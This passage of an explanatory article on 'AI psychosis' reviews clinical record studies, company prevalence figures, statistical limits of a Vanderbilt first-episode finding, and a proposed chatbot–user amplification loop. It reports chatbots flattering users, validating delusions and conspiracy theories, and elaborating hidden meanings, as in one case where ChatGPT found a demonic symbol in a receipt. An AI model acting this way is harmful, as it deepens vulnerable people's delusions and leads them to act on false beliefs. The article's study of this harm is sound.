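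Critics also say the term "AI psychosis" covers too much. Torous says that any case involving AI now gets the label, and that this draws attention away from people who may really have AI-induced psychosis. Morrin and colleagues advise clinicians to consider first whether a familiar condition explains the symptoms better: a primary psychotic disorder, a mood disorder with psychotic features, drug use, dementia, or a form of obsessive–compulsive disorder in which the person keeps asking for reassurance. These conditions need different treatments, so a doctor who looks no further than "AI psychosis" may miss a mania that medicine would control. Carlbring and Andersson regard AI psychosis as a familiar illness in a modern form, although they accept that a chatbot can reinforce a delusion more easily than older media could.

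The catalyst case, in which a healthy person becomes ill, best matches the popular idea of AI psychosis, and Torous considers it the truest form. But the word "psychosis" may fit these cases worst. If Augustin and colleagues are right that such people have more in common with believers in conspiracy theories than with schizophrenia patients, some of them may not be psychotic in the usual sense.

Defenders of the label mostly concede that it is imprecise. Futurism's *Chatbot on the Brain* argues that a shared term got people to notice the problem when there was little academic research, and that this benefit outweighs the term's slight inaccuracy. Hudon and Stip keep the term, provided it is used as a description and not as a diagnosis.

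If clinicians used one agreed phrase in their notes, the next team to search records could also find cases much faster than the Vanderbilt team did. But, as Torous describes, doctors who have a phrase ready will tend to use it, so the search results would reflect how popular the phrase was as well as how common the illness was.

The argument over the term continued through 2026. Articles citing Clegg's *Shoggoths, Sycophancy, Psychosis, Oh My* (2025) include Parnell's "Stop calling it 'AI psychosis'" and a preprint by Chereches, "Over-Defined, Under-Operationalized", on how different disciplines understand the term. Operationalising a term means turning it into a rule that two people could apply to the same patient and get the same answer. The Vanderbilt raters had such a rule, though nobody has validated it. A team that repeats the study could avoid much of the dispute by recording separately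 whether the patient used a chatbot, which symptoms came first, what the delusion was about and what the chatbot wrote. Readers who prefer a different definition could then recount the cases.

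## How rare it is

Psychiatric News calls AI psychosis "rare overall". The Vanderbilt study found 28 cases among 215,712 mental health patients, which is 0.013%, or about one in 7,700. With the same underlying risk, chance could have made such a small count noticeably higher or lower. The 95% range is about 19 to 40 cases, or roughly 0.009% to 0.019% of patients (between one in 11,600 and one in 5,300). This range doesn't account for patients whom the search missed or the raters misjudged, and those errors could be much larger.

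The 215,712 patients include everyone who came for any kind of mental health care, even a single appointment about insomnia. Most of them presumably had no psychosis, so the rate among people with psychosis must be well above 0.013%. If one patient in 20 had a psychotic illness (a made-up figure), that would be about 10,800 people, and the 28 cases would be about one in 385 of them.

The 0.013% figure is also not the rate among chatbot users, which can't be calculated because nobody asked every patient about chatbot use. It isn't the rate in the general public either. Most people never see a psychiatrist and have a lower risk of psychosis than those who do, but the 28 cases leave out anyone who became deluded and never sought care.

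The figure is also an average over 40 months in which chatbot use grew greatly. Four of the 28 cases came in the 17 months before the release of GPT-4o, about one every four months, and the other 24 came in the 23 months afterwards, about one a month. GPT-4o may not have caused the rise, because more people were using chatbots by then and more clinicians had heard of the problem. Whatever the cause, the average probably understates how often Vanderbilt was recording such cases by 2026.

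### The Danish records

Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard had already searched psychiatric records in Denmark. Their paper, *Potentially Harmful Consequences of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbot Use Among Patients With Mental Illness* (2026), covers the public psychiatric service of the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million inhabitants. Between 1 September 2022 and 12 June 2025, the service saw 53,974 patients, and its staff wrote 10.7 million notes about them.

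The team searched the notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten misspellings of each, suggested by ChatGPT, such as "chatpot" and "ChatJPT". The search found 181 notes from 126 patients. Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen each read all the notes for signs that chatbot use might be contributing to a patient's symptoms. They discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed.

The team found possible harm in 38 patients, or 0.07% of everyone the service had seen. Delusions were the most common problem, affecting 11 patients (0.02%, or one in 4,900). Six patients had suicidal thoughts or had harmed themselves. Five had eating disorders, and chatbots can help such patients count calories. The rest had mania, obsessions, depression, anxiety or one of a few other problems, each affecting fewer than five patients. Danish privacy rules kept the team from describing individual cases.

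The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive. Some asked about their symptoms, some used the chatbot for something like talk therapy, and others wanted company. Another 20 patients used chatbots for help with practical tasks. The assessors saw possible harm in 30% of the patients whose notes mentioned a chatbot, while the Vanderbilt raters linked chatbot use to worse symptoms in 62% of the documented users. The Vanderbilt figure was likely to be higher because that study included only patients with psychosis.

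The Danish 0.07% includes eating disorders, suicidal thoughts and much else that Vanderbilt excluded, so comparing it with Vanderbilt's 0.013% doesn't show that the problem is five times as common in Denmark. The Danish 0.02% for delusions is a closer match, and with only 11 cases its 95% range (about 0.010% to 0.036%) overlaps Vanderbilt's.

Even those two figures measure different things. The Danish assessors required only a potential contribution from a chatbot, and a delusion about a chatbot could qualify. Vanderbilt required a primary diagnosis that included psychosis. The Danish search ended ten months earlier and left out the word "AI", which Vanderbilt's included. The Danish service treats people whose problems are serious enough for specialist psychiatry, and its records held nearly 200 notes per patient, compared with 2.7 encounters per patient at Vanderbilt. An encounter can produce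 several notes, but Danish staff clearly had many more chances to mention a chatbot.

The Danish researchers write that "the results do not speak to the incidence rate", which is the rate at which new cases appear in a population over a given time. They explain that staff had not systematically asked patients about chatbots and that the search terms were narrow.

### How cases go missing

A search of medical records counts a case of AI psychosis only if the patient or a relative tells a clinician about the chatbot, the clinician writes it down, the note contains one of the search words, and a rater decides that the chatbot mattered.

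Some patients don't tell clinicians everything about their chatbot use. A man who believes he talks privately with God through a chatbot may decide not to tell a psychiatrist. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, notes that in some reported cases the patient admits to using a chatbot but doesn't reveal what he told it. The clinician then doesn't learn about the delusion the chatbot was encouraging, and a study like Vanderbilt's could count the patient as a neutral user.

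Clinicians' notes depend on what they think is important. In Denmark, notes describing possible harm became more frequent over time. In *New research*, an Aarhus University press release about the study, Østergaard attributes part of the increase to greater awareness among the staff who write the notes. If he is right, staff had previously left out some of what they heard, or had not asked.

The search words then exclude more cases. The Danish team searched for ChatGPT by name but for none of its competitors, so a note about a patient in love with a Replika companion would have matched only if it also used a word like "chatbot". Finally, a rater may reasonably decide that a short, vague note doesn't show enough to count as a case.

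The losses multiply. Suppose that half of all patients with AI psychosis tell a clinician about it, that clinicians write down half of what they hear, that the search words match 80% of those notes, and that raters recognise half of the matches:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.1

One case in ten would then pass all four steps. Vanderbilt's 28 cases would imply a total of 280, or 0.13% of its mental health patients (about one in 770). No one has measured any of these four proportions at Vanderbilt. The table shows how much the estimate depends on them, assuming for simplicity that a case has the same chance of passing each step.

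| Chance of surviving each step | Chance of surviving all four | True cases behind the 28 | Share of Vanderbilt's patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 43 | 0.02% |
| 70% | 24% | 117 | 0.05% |
| 50% | 6% | 448 | 0.21% |
| 30% | 0.8% | 3,457 | 1.6% |

The last row is hard to believe. If one Vanderbilt patient in 20 had a psychotic illness, that row would mean chatbots played a part in almost a third of those illnesses. The middle rows are quite possible, though they assume that all 28 recorded cases are genuine. If the raters wrongly blamed a chatbot in eight of them, a tenfold correction to the remaining 20 would give 200 cases instead of 280.

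This calculation covers only people who came for care. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) suggests that others may never have come to a psychiatrist's attention. The survey collected 95 accounts from people who had suffered harm and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others who had watched someone else suffer it. Only 32.4% of the accounts mentioned a previous mental illness, and 5.9% a previous psychosis. The researchers coded 102 of the 185 accounts as involving delusions.

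The survey can't provide a rate either. People who answer a survey about chatbot harm are not typical of chatbot users, and an ex-partner may not know someone's psychiatric history. The most common theme among the delusional cases was a belief that the AI was conscious, which some people hold without being ill. But if even a modest share of the people described in the survey were psychotic and never sought treatment, no search of hospital records would find them.

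### What the companies can count

AI companies can see the conversations of people who never visit a clinic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) reported that in a given week, about 0.07% of active users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania.

ChatGPT reportedly had 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% comes to about 560,000 people. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a paper on whether AI psychosis should be a separate diagnosis, gives that total but says it is unclear whether these people had psychosis or AI-associated delusions. The paper appeared in August 2026 and still relied on the October 2025 estimate. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* raised the number of weekly users to more than 900 million but gave no new percentage.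 At the old rate, that would be more than 630,000 people a week. OpenAI had warned, however, that its estimates might change materially as its methods and users changed.

When signs of psychosis are rare, a system that scans messages for them can easily raise more false alarms than correct ones. OpenAI compares this to medical testing. Suppose a disease affects one person in 10,000, and a test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. In a million people, 100 have the disease and the test finds 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 healthy people, which is 9,999. Only about one in 100 of the people it flags is ill.

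OpenAI's announcement gives no false-alarm rate. If the system wrongly flagged one user in 2,000 each week, false alarms would account for 0.05 percentage points of the reported 0.07%. The system must also miss some people, such as a man who calmly asks for help wording a letter to the agents he believes are following him.

Even a correct flag is not a diagnosis. To diagnose psychosis, a clinician finds out how long the beliefs have lasted, whether the patient can doubt them, how the patient is sleeping and eating, and whether drugs or another illness could be responsible. A message rarely contains this information. The person who sent it may be a novelist writing a paranoid character, or a mother who has pasted in her son's texts to ask what is wrong with him. The system flags mania as well as psychosis, and OpenAI classes an isolated delusion as a less severe sign than either. The 0.07%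 may therefore exclude someone whose only symptom is a conviction that he has overturned modern physics, although he is the kind of person the newspapers wrote about.

The estimate also doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. At NIMH's yearly rate for new psychosis, 800 million people would have 120,000 to 800,000 new cases a year even without chatbots. People who become psychotic use ChatGPT as other people do, and some of them write to it about their delusions. OpenAI's 0.07% matches the Danish share of patients with possible harm only by coincidence. OpenAI's figure covers a single week of ChatGPT users, whatever the reason for their symptoms, while the Danish figure covers nearly three years of psychiatric patients with any kind of suspected harm.

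A later company study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), instead rated what a conversation might do to the user. It used an automated tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where several of the researchers work. Fewer than one conversation in 1,000 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In some, Claude had endorsed elaborate stories of persecution or told users that their grand spiritual identities were real. Some users later acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had validated.

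These figures are for conversations rather than people, and one user can have hundreds. False beliefs also include much more than delusions, since anyone can come away from a chatbot misinformed. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with a moderate or severe potential to mislead or otherwise disempower users became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. But that result comes from conversations on which users chose to give feedback, so a change in who gave feedback could explain the increase.

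### A wave that never came, or the tip of an iceberg

Psychiatrists who treat psychosis disagree about how many cases of AI psychosis they are missing. Torous told Harvard Gazette in April 2026 that when he began reading about AI psychosis he expected a wave of patients in his clinic, but "the wave never came". He said what he and his colleagues see in emergency departments and outpatient clinics is very different from what the press describes. Østergaard, by contrast, told Aarhus University that his study had found only "the tip of the iceberg", because it could identify only the cases that staff had described in the records.

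Other clinicians' experience doesn't settle the matter. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, counted a dozen people in 2025 who had been hospitalized for psychotic episodes in which AI had "played a significant role", according to Futurism. JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results* describes a poll of the society's members in early 2026. It asked whether AI or a chatbot had influenced the beliefs or symptoms of anyone they had treated, and 31 of the 93 who answered said yes. But the published summary describes the same answers as encounters with people using AI for mental health purposes, which is a much weaker claim. Members of a digital psychiatry society are also more likely than most clinicians to ask about chatbots, and a member who had seen only one such patient in several years would still have answered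 yes.

Torous and Østergaard could both be right, because they are partly talking about different things. Torous is comfortable calling AI "very rare" as a catalyst, and he thinks it more often amplifies a delusion, helps develop it or becomes its object. The Vanderbilt study found three catalyst cases among 215,712 patients, or about one in 72,000, which supports his first point. Østergaard is talking about any kind of harm to people who already have a mental illness.

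Few psychiatrists would notice if the true rate were ten times the recorded one. At Vanderbilt's recorded rate, a psychiatrist with 1,000 patients of all kinds would expect 0.13 cases, so only about one such psychiatrist in eight would have seen any. At ten times that rate, they would average 1.3 cases each over more than three years. That would still add up to a great many patients across a whole country.

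Torous specialises in psychosis, so he should see more cases than most. But his evidence is that patients aren't coming to hospital saying that AI caused their illness, and patients with this problem would seldom say so, because someone who thinks a chatbot has shown him the truth has no reason to complain about it. Østergaard is surely right that records miss cases, but we can't tell from this how many. A tenfold undercount at Vanderbilt is believable, but a hundredfold one would mean that chatbots had affected 1.3% of all its mental health patients. It is hard to see how clinicians who were already looking out for such cases could have missed so many.

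The most direct way for a hospital to find out would be to interview, say, 1,000 consecutive patients with psychosis, and their families, about chatbot use, and then run a keyword search on the same patients' notes. If the interviews turned up 30 cases and the search three, the one-in-ten figure, now a guess, would be backed by a measurement. If the interviews turned up only four, the notes would be capturing most cases.

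Chat logs would help with cases that patients can't or won't describe. UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* reports that Karthik Sarma, a psychiatry resident at UCSF, is leading a study that invites patients to send in their chatbot conversations. His group will compare these with what it knows about the patients' mental health, which could show how often a chatbot reinforced a delusion without the clinic knowing. The patients are volunteers, though, and those with the most alarming logs may be the least willing to share them. One member who answered the society's survey wanted AI companies to give independent researchers anonymised conversations. If researchers could also check those conversations against clinical assessments, they could work out how many of OpenAI's flags are false alarms.

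Neither approach reaches people who never seek care. To include them, researchers would need to follow a sample of the general population over time, as Shah and Morrin recommend in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*. Counting new cases of psychosis in a region might take less work, but it would reveal an effect only if chatbots made healthy people psychotic often enough to raise the total noticeably. A region of a million people with 50 new cases per 100,000 would have 500 a year, and chance alone could move that total by about 40 in either direction, so 25 extra cases caused by chatbots would not stand out.

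## What the first-episode finding means

Most of the Vanderbilt patients with AI psychosis were in a first psychotic episode. This finding describes 28 patients, and the reported figures don't establish that people in a first episode are especially likely to develop AI psychosis. Establishing that would require comparing how often AI psychosis occurs among everyone in a first episode and among everyone who has been psychotic before. Clinicians need that comparison to decide which patients to worry about.

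The two claims were soon confused. The abstract of the team's preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, makes only the first, that most affected patients were in their first episode. The headline in Psychiatric News made the second, that AI psychosis is more common in first-episode patients. Two weeks later, Dolan (2026) wrote in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* that these patients "may be most vulnerable".

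The team measured P(first episode | AI psychosis), the chance that a patient with AI psychosis is in a first episode. The headlines are about P(AI psychosis | first episode), the chance that a patient in a first episode has AI psychosis. Most children who break an arm are right-handed, but only because most children are right-handed. Similarly, the 61% figure is striking only if first episodes make up much less than 61% of all psychosis.

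### From a share to a rate

Suppose that N patients at the centre had psychosis and that a share f of them were in a first episode. The rate of AI psychosis among first-episode patients is then 17/(fN), and the rate among the others is 11/((1 − f)N). Dividing the first by the second removes N:

ratio of rates = (17/11) × (1 − f)/f

Neither Psychiatric News nor Лищук reports f. The table therefore uses made-up values for f and an assumed total of 10,000 patients with psychosis, which makes the rates easier to picture.

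| Share of first episodes (f) | AI psychosis per 1,000 first-episode patients | AI psychosis per 1,000 other patients | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17.0 | 1.2 | 14 |
| 20% | 8.5 | 1.4 | 6 |
| 30% | 5.7 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 61% | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1 |

First-episode patients would have the same rate as the others if they made up 61% of all Vanderbilt's psychosis patients, but 14 times the rate if they made up only 10%. The ratio is also uncertain because it is based on only 28 cases. Even if the first-episode share were known to be 20%, the 95% range for the ratio would be about 3 to 13.

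The comparison groups give a rough estimate of f. Of the 45 patients who were neutral users or had AI-themed delusions, 11 (24%) were in a first episode, which would make the ratio 4.8. But these patients entered the study because their notes mentioned AI, and such patients may be younger than most people with psychosis. If so, f is lower than 24% and the ratio is higher.

Records from another American hospital also suggest that f is well below 61%. Eun, Iles‑Shih and colleagues (2026), in *A Retrospective Cohort Study of Hospitalised Patients With First‑Episode Substance‑Induced Psychosis*, reviewed 3,175 patients discharged from the psychiatric wards of a public hospital in Seattle between 2021 and 2024. They found 174 patients in a first known episode of psychosis, which doctors attributed to drugs in 84 cases. For those 174 to make up 61% of the psychosis patients, only about 285 of the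 3,175 could have had psychosis, which is very unlikely for psychiatric wards in a large city. The team counted only patients aged 18 to 39 and excluded psychosis due to mood disorders, so the true number of first episodes was higher, but even doubling it wouldn't change the conclusion.

The recorded rate of AI psychosis is therefore very probably higher in first-episode patients, but nobody has shown by how much. Vanderbilt could find out fairly easily by counting first episodes among all its psychosis patients in the same 40 months.

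### How much the small numbers can bear

The study reports p = 0.006 for the comparison with neutral users (17 of 28 against 3 of 17) and p = 0.03 for the comparison with AI-themed delusions (17 of 28 against 8 of 28). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if first episodes were equally common in both groups. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, gives the same two values.

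The 61% figure has a 95% range of about 42% to 76%, so although it is a majority of these 28 patients, the true share among all such patients could be somewhat under half. The ranges for the comparison groups are about as wide, at 6% to 41% for neutral users and 15% to 47% for patients with AI-themed delusions.

The team also made several comparisons, and Лищук's article mentions seven: two of first episodes, and one each of age, diagnosis, past admissions, prescriptions and suicide attempts. If the groups didn't really differ in any of these and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 30% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold to about 0.007. The comparison with neutral users just meets this threshold, while the results for AI-themed delusions, age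 (p = 0.02) and unspecified psychosis (p = 0.03) don't. The correction is probably too strict here, because age, diagnosis and first episodes are related, so the tests overlap. But it is still a reason to put more trust in the comparison with neutral users.

Reclassifying a few patients would also change the test results. Moving two of the 17 first-episode patients to the neutral-use group would raise p to 0.07. In the comparison with AI-themed delusions, moving a single patient would raise it to 0.06. A result that depends on one or two judgements needs repeating, though a p-value slightly above 0.05 doesn't mean there is no difference.

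The same patients can also be compared by whether they were in a first episode, which is closer to the claim in the headlines. Of the 45 patients with documented chatbot use, 20 were in a first episode, and the raters judged that a chatbot had made 17 of them (85%) worse. They judged the same of 11 of the 25 patients (44%) who had been psychotic before.

Both percentages are too high as estimates of risk, since clinicians seldom write down harmless chatbot use, but the difference between them could still hold. If clinicians had left out nine of every ten harmless users in both groups, restoring them would give 17 of 47 first-episode patients (36%) and 11 of 151 others (7%), so the first-episode percentage would still be much higher. The difference would be misleading if clinicians recorded harmless use more readily in one group than in the other.

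### Which episodes count as first

According to Лищук, the team checked whether clinicians had documented chatbot use when the patient first presented with psychotic symptoms. If they had, the chatbot use was part of the first episode. The check can't have worked the same way for patients with AI-themed delusions, who by definition had no documented use. For them, the team presumably asked only whether this was their first psychotic episode.

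A hospital's records may not include earlier care elsewhere. If a man was psychotic at 19 in another state and comes to Vanderbilt at 24, his records there may begin with what looks like a first episode. His doctors would normally ask about his past, but he may be too ill or too suspicious to tell them.

Even a national register can miss earlier illness. In *Enhancing identification of nonaffective psychosis in register-based studies*, Holm, Suokas and colleagues (2024) looked for Finns whose first registered diagnosis of a psychotic disorder, not counting psychosis due to a mood disorder, came between 2010 and 2018. They excluded anyone with such a diagnosis from 1996 to 2009 and removed the least reliable cases, which left 41,032 people. Of these, 39% had bought antipsychotic medicine at least a year before their first registered diagnosis. Half of those buyers had already qualified for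 a special reimbursement for severe mental illness. Some of the others may have taken the medicine for symptoms that were not psychosis. Holm and colleagues conclude that a new diagnosis does not always mean a first episode, especially in older patients.

The error is probably smaller at Vanderbilt, where patients with AI psychosis had a median age of 27.5, compared with an average of 44 in the final Finnish sample, and so had less time to have had hidden episodes. If hidden episodes are more common in older patients, they would have inflated the first-episode share more in the comparison groups, which were older. The true gap could therefore be larger than the reported one.

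Other researchers have used stricter checks. In Seattle, Eun and colleagues read notes from other hospitals when available. A second reviewer examined the doubtful cases, and a third settled any disagreement. *Patterns of symptoms before a diagnosis of first episode psychosis*, a study of British general practice records, included only patients who had been registered with a participating practice for at least five years and had no antipsychotic prescription more than a year before the recorded episode. A study at an American hospital that required five years of the hospital's own records would have to exclude many patients. *Ten-year audit of clients presenting to a specialised service for young people* avoids the term "first episode" because staff had not always assessed when episodes began or how many a person had had. It uses "recent psychosis" for episodes that fell within two months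 of referral.

The definition of "first episode" matters as much as the checking. When Eun and colleagues also included patients whose psychosis had begun up to three years before the hospital stay, their sample grew from 174 to 304. Many clinics use this broader definition. Under it, Vanderbilt's 61% would probably rise, but so would the shares in the comparison groups and f. A ratio of rates makes sense only if the same definition is used for the 17 patients and for f.

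A check at first presentation can also miss chatbot use that starts later. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a mission. A first-episode programme diagnosed him and prescribed an antipsychotic, but after six weeks he had improved only a little. By then he had gone from a few hours of gaming and social media to spending most evenings alone with an AI. He was still in his first episode, but notes from his first visit might not have mentioned a chatbot.

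Clinicians can also disagree about whether an illness is new. In *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, pairs of clinicians read 185 accounts of harm and judged whether each described the first presentation of a new mental illness. They agreed 74% of the time, but much of that agreement could have been due to chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was only 0.35. After a third rater settled the disagreements, 44.9% of the accounts suggested a new illness and 11.4% suggested the worsening of an existing one.

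The new illness was not always psychosis. The figure was 31.6% in accounts by the affected people and 58.9% in accounts by others, whom the survey did not ask about previous diagnoses. The figure therefore only weakly supports the Vanderbilt finding.

### Younger patients and fuller questions

AI psychosis could be more common in first-episode patients simply because of their age. Psychosis usually begins in young adulthood, and patients with AI psychosis were younger than the other patients. Young people may use chatbots more, or use them for more personal matters. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, a survey that also covers young adults, found that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and that the share was highest among those aged 18 to 21, at 24.1%.

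A made-up example shows how much age might explain. Suppose 40% of psychosis patients are under 30, and half of these younger patients but only a tenth of the older ones are in a first episode. First-episode patients then make up 26% of the total. If being under 30 quadruples the risk of AI psychosis and being in a first episode makes no difference, first-episode patients would still make up 39% of AI psychosis cases. Age alone would then account for more than a third of the gap between 26% and Vanderbilt's 61%.

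The neutral-use group contained three first-episode patients. This is weak evidence against the explanation that young patients merely use chatbots more, since that should make both harmless and harmful use more common among them and put many first-episode patients in the neutral-use group too. But young patients may also use chatbots differently, such as by confiding in them at night. To separate the effect of age from that of being in a first episode, researchers would need to compare first-episode patients with others of the same age, and 28 cases are too few for that.

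Doctors may also ask new patients more questions. When someone becomes psychotic for the first time, they want to know when it started, what drugs he has taken and how he has been spending his time. If a man with a 15-year history of schizophrenia relapses after stopping his medicine, his doctor already has an explanation and may never ask about ChatGPT. A chatbot's influence may then go unrecorded, because many patients may not mention it themselves. Of the young people who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot, 63.3% had told no one. If clinicians discovered a chatbot's influence twice as often in new patients as in established ones, the true ratio of rates would be half the recorded one, falling from 3.6 to 1.8 at f = 30%.

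Fuller questioning should also uncover harmless use, so it doesn't easily explain why so few neutral users were in a first episode. But it could still affect which group a patient ended up in. A clinician taking a detailed history might record that a delusion grew after weeks of conversation with a chatbot, while one writing a brief note on a long-term patient might record only that he uses chatbots. The raters may also have found it easier to blame a chatbot when there was no earlier illness to blame. And people who have been ill for years usually see clinicians more often, which gives them more chances to mention harmless use. This would raise the share of long-term patients in the neutral-use group even if first-episode patients were no more vulnerable.

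*An Echo Chamber of One* argues that recognising AI-associated psychosis as a diagnosis could lead clinicians to ask routinely about chatbots when they assess new-onset psychosis. That may well be good medicine, but if clinicians didn't ask long-term patients the same questions, later searches of the records would find an even larger share of the cases in first episodes.

### A survey that asked everyone the same questions

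Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, largely avoided both problems by surveying only young people and asking them all the same questions. In July 2025 they surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. After removing incomplete and inattentive responses, they had 952 people.

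They measured risk with the brief version of the Prodromal Questionnaire, which asks about 21 unusual experiences and how distressing each one is. They counted a distress score of 20 or more as elevated risk, and 267 people (28%) reached it. A score that high is a reason for a proper assessment, but it does not by itself establish that someone is at clinical high risk.

People at elevated risk were no more likely than the others to have ever used generative AI, and about nine in ten in both groups had. But among the 846 users, 22.0% of those at elevated risk used it several times a day, compared with 9.9% of the others. Those at elevated risk were also more likely to start six or more conversations on a typical day of use (18.0% against 9.5%), though session length did not clearly differ. They were also more likely to regard the AI as a friend (50.6% against 28.9%) or as a therapist (46.5%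 against 22.0%).

Buck and Maheux also wrote 16 statements about delusion-like experiences with AI. Depending on the statement, between 13.3% and 30.7% of users at elevated risk agreed, compared with 2.8% to 14.7% of the others. For example, 17.0% of the elevated-risk group agreed that AI gave them facts about how people were working to harm them, compared with 3.1% of the others. For the statement that AI could reveal they were special, unique or powerful, the figures were 28.2% and 8.8%.

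Some of the statements don't describe a conversation with a chatbot, and some aren't very strange. The 30.7% at the top of the range agreed that AI systems are basically an attempt by powerful people to control the world. Many people with no sign of psychosis hold that opinion, including 14.7% of the lower-risk users. The results are also somewhat circular, as Buck and Maheux acknowledge, because someone who reports suspicious thoughts on the risk questionnaire is likely to report suspicious thoughts about AI too.

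The survey included people at lower risk, so it has the denominators that are missing from the reports on Vanderbilt. Using AI several times a day was more than twice as common among people at elevated risk, yet 60 of the 113 people who used it that often were at lower risk. Researchers who examined only those 113 people could have drawn the opposite conclusion.

The survey makes it less likely that age explains everything, since people with more psychosis-like symptoms used AI more heavily even within a narrow age band. It can't confirm the Vanderbilt finding, because it did not compare first-episode patients with people who had been psychotic before. Buck and Maheux also measured symptoms and AI use only once, at the same time, so the survey can't show whether frightening thoughts lead people to a chatbot, long conversations make the thoughts worse, or something else, such as loneliness,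 increases both. The survey also didn't establish whether the chatbot's replies did any harm. Someone who told a chatbot about a plot could agree with the same survey statement whether the chatbot encouraged the belief or gently questioned it.

Buck and Maheux call for studies that follow people over time. To test the claim about first episodes with such a study, researchers would have to enrol both new and long-term patients, ask all of them about chatbot use at every visit, and record whether heavier use came before or after a change in symptoms.

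## How a chatbot can strengthen a forming delusion

Julia Sheffield, the Vanderbilt study's co-investigator, told Psychiatric News that the start of psychosis is confusing and odd, and that people at this stage are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. On her account, this need for answers might make them especially vulnerable to chatbots, whose explanations may then make the illness worse.

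There is some evidence for the first half of Sheffield's explanation. According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, people in a first episode often use search engines to look up what they are starting to perceive, and a chatbot can take a search engine's place. Someone who searches for "why do strangers keep looking at me" gets pages written for a general audience, and some of them will mention anxiety or psychosis. A chatbot instead writes a single answer based on the person's own description. But Sheffield's explanation is still a clinician's interpretation, since her team did not ask the 28 patients why they had started talking to a chatbot.

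### Aberrant salience

The theory of aberrant salience helps explain why the early stages of psychosis raise so many questions. Salience is the quality that makes something stand out as important. Normally a shout or a familiar face stands out and most of the background doesn't. In aberrant salience, ordinary things stand out too. A parked car, a stranger's cough or the order of songs on the radio seems full of meaning, although the person can't say what the meaning is. Many researchers suspect that dopamine is involved. This chemical messenger helps mark events as worth attention, and most antipsychotic medicines block its effects.

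On this theory, the delusion comes afterwards, as an explanation. If agents are following him, the car and the cough make sense.

Shah and Morrin apply the theory to their patient in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*. The patient had talked to a chatbot at length to make sense of a psychedelic experience, and it recast his symptoms as part of a spiritual awakening. They suggest that its replies, which were validating and grandiose and echoed his mood, made his thoughts and experiences seem even more significant. If so, a chatbot could strengthen the feeling that there is something to explain as well as supply an explanation. But nobody measured salience in this patient, and drugs can cause similar experiences without a chatbot.

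### The proposed loop

Several groups of researchers have proposed that a chatbot and its user can push each other further from reality. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, a paper on possible mechanisms, describes such a cycle, which often begins with ordinary use. Someone finds a chatbot helpful for work or study, comes to trust it and moves on to personal or philosophical questions. They may tell it things they wouldn't tell a person because they worry less about being judged.

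Suppose a student who uses a chatbot in this way notices his birthday in several car number plates and asks the chatbot whether it could mean something. The idea is still tentative, and a friend's shrug might end it. Instead, the chatbot replies that the pattern is striking and worth exploring.

The chatbot's agreement is the best-supported step in the loop, with evidence from both tests and real conversations. Augustin and colleagues also cite research suggesting that chatbots agree more readily when users state a belief firmly and in the first person ("I know these plates are meant for me"). A chatbot could therefore agree more as the user becomes more certain of the belief.

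The student sends more number plates, and the chatbot works them into a system. Augustin and colleagues call this "hyperpersonalized generation", in which the chatbot builds new content from the user's ideas and history. One of their examples seems to be a 56-year-old man whose case was reported by The Wall Street Journal. He asked ChatGPT to check a receipt for Chinese food for hidden messages, and it claimed to find references to his mother, a former girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol. Such cases show that chatbots elaborate on users' ideas this way, but not how often. The elaboration may be persuasive partly because it is long. Augustin and colleagues mention research in which longer explanations made users more confident in an answer even when the answer was no more accurate.

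The student now spends more hours on the project. A friend would get bored or worried, but the chatbot keeps replying for as long as he types. He goes to bed at four in the morning and stops seeing people. Lack of sleep can bring on psychosis, and Sheffield says that isolation worsens mental health in general, so both could plausibly do harm. It is less clear that chatbots cause patients' sleep loss and isolation. Broken sleep and withdrawal are also early signs of psychosis, and the woman whom Pierre and colleagues treated was short of sleep both before and while she used the chatbot.

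Because he sees fewer people, nobody tells him that number plates are random. The chatbot could, but according to Augustin and colleagues, Sharma's team analysed Claude conversations and found that users rarely asked Claude to test their beliefs against reality. The idea that chatbot users' delusions get worse when fewer people contradict them is mostly conjecture.

In the last step, the student becomes convinced and writes his next message with more certainty than the one before. Augustin and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that sycophantic chatbots make people more certain of their beliefs, and research in which small errors of judgement grew as people and an AI system influenced each other. But that research wasn't about delusions, and people may be easier to sway on everyday judgements than on a belief that they are being hunted.

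Augustin and colleagues call the whole process an "amplification spiral", a phrase they took from people who had been through it. They present it as a hypothesis. Each part has some support, but nobody has shown that the parts combine to produce delusions, and the model doesn't explain why only a minority of heavy users become ill. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* describes it as equally plausible that already vulnerable people use chatbots heavily, and that the heavy use then makes their condition worse.

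### How ChatGPT replied to psychotic messages

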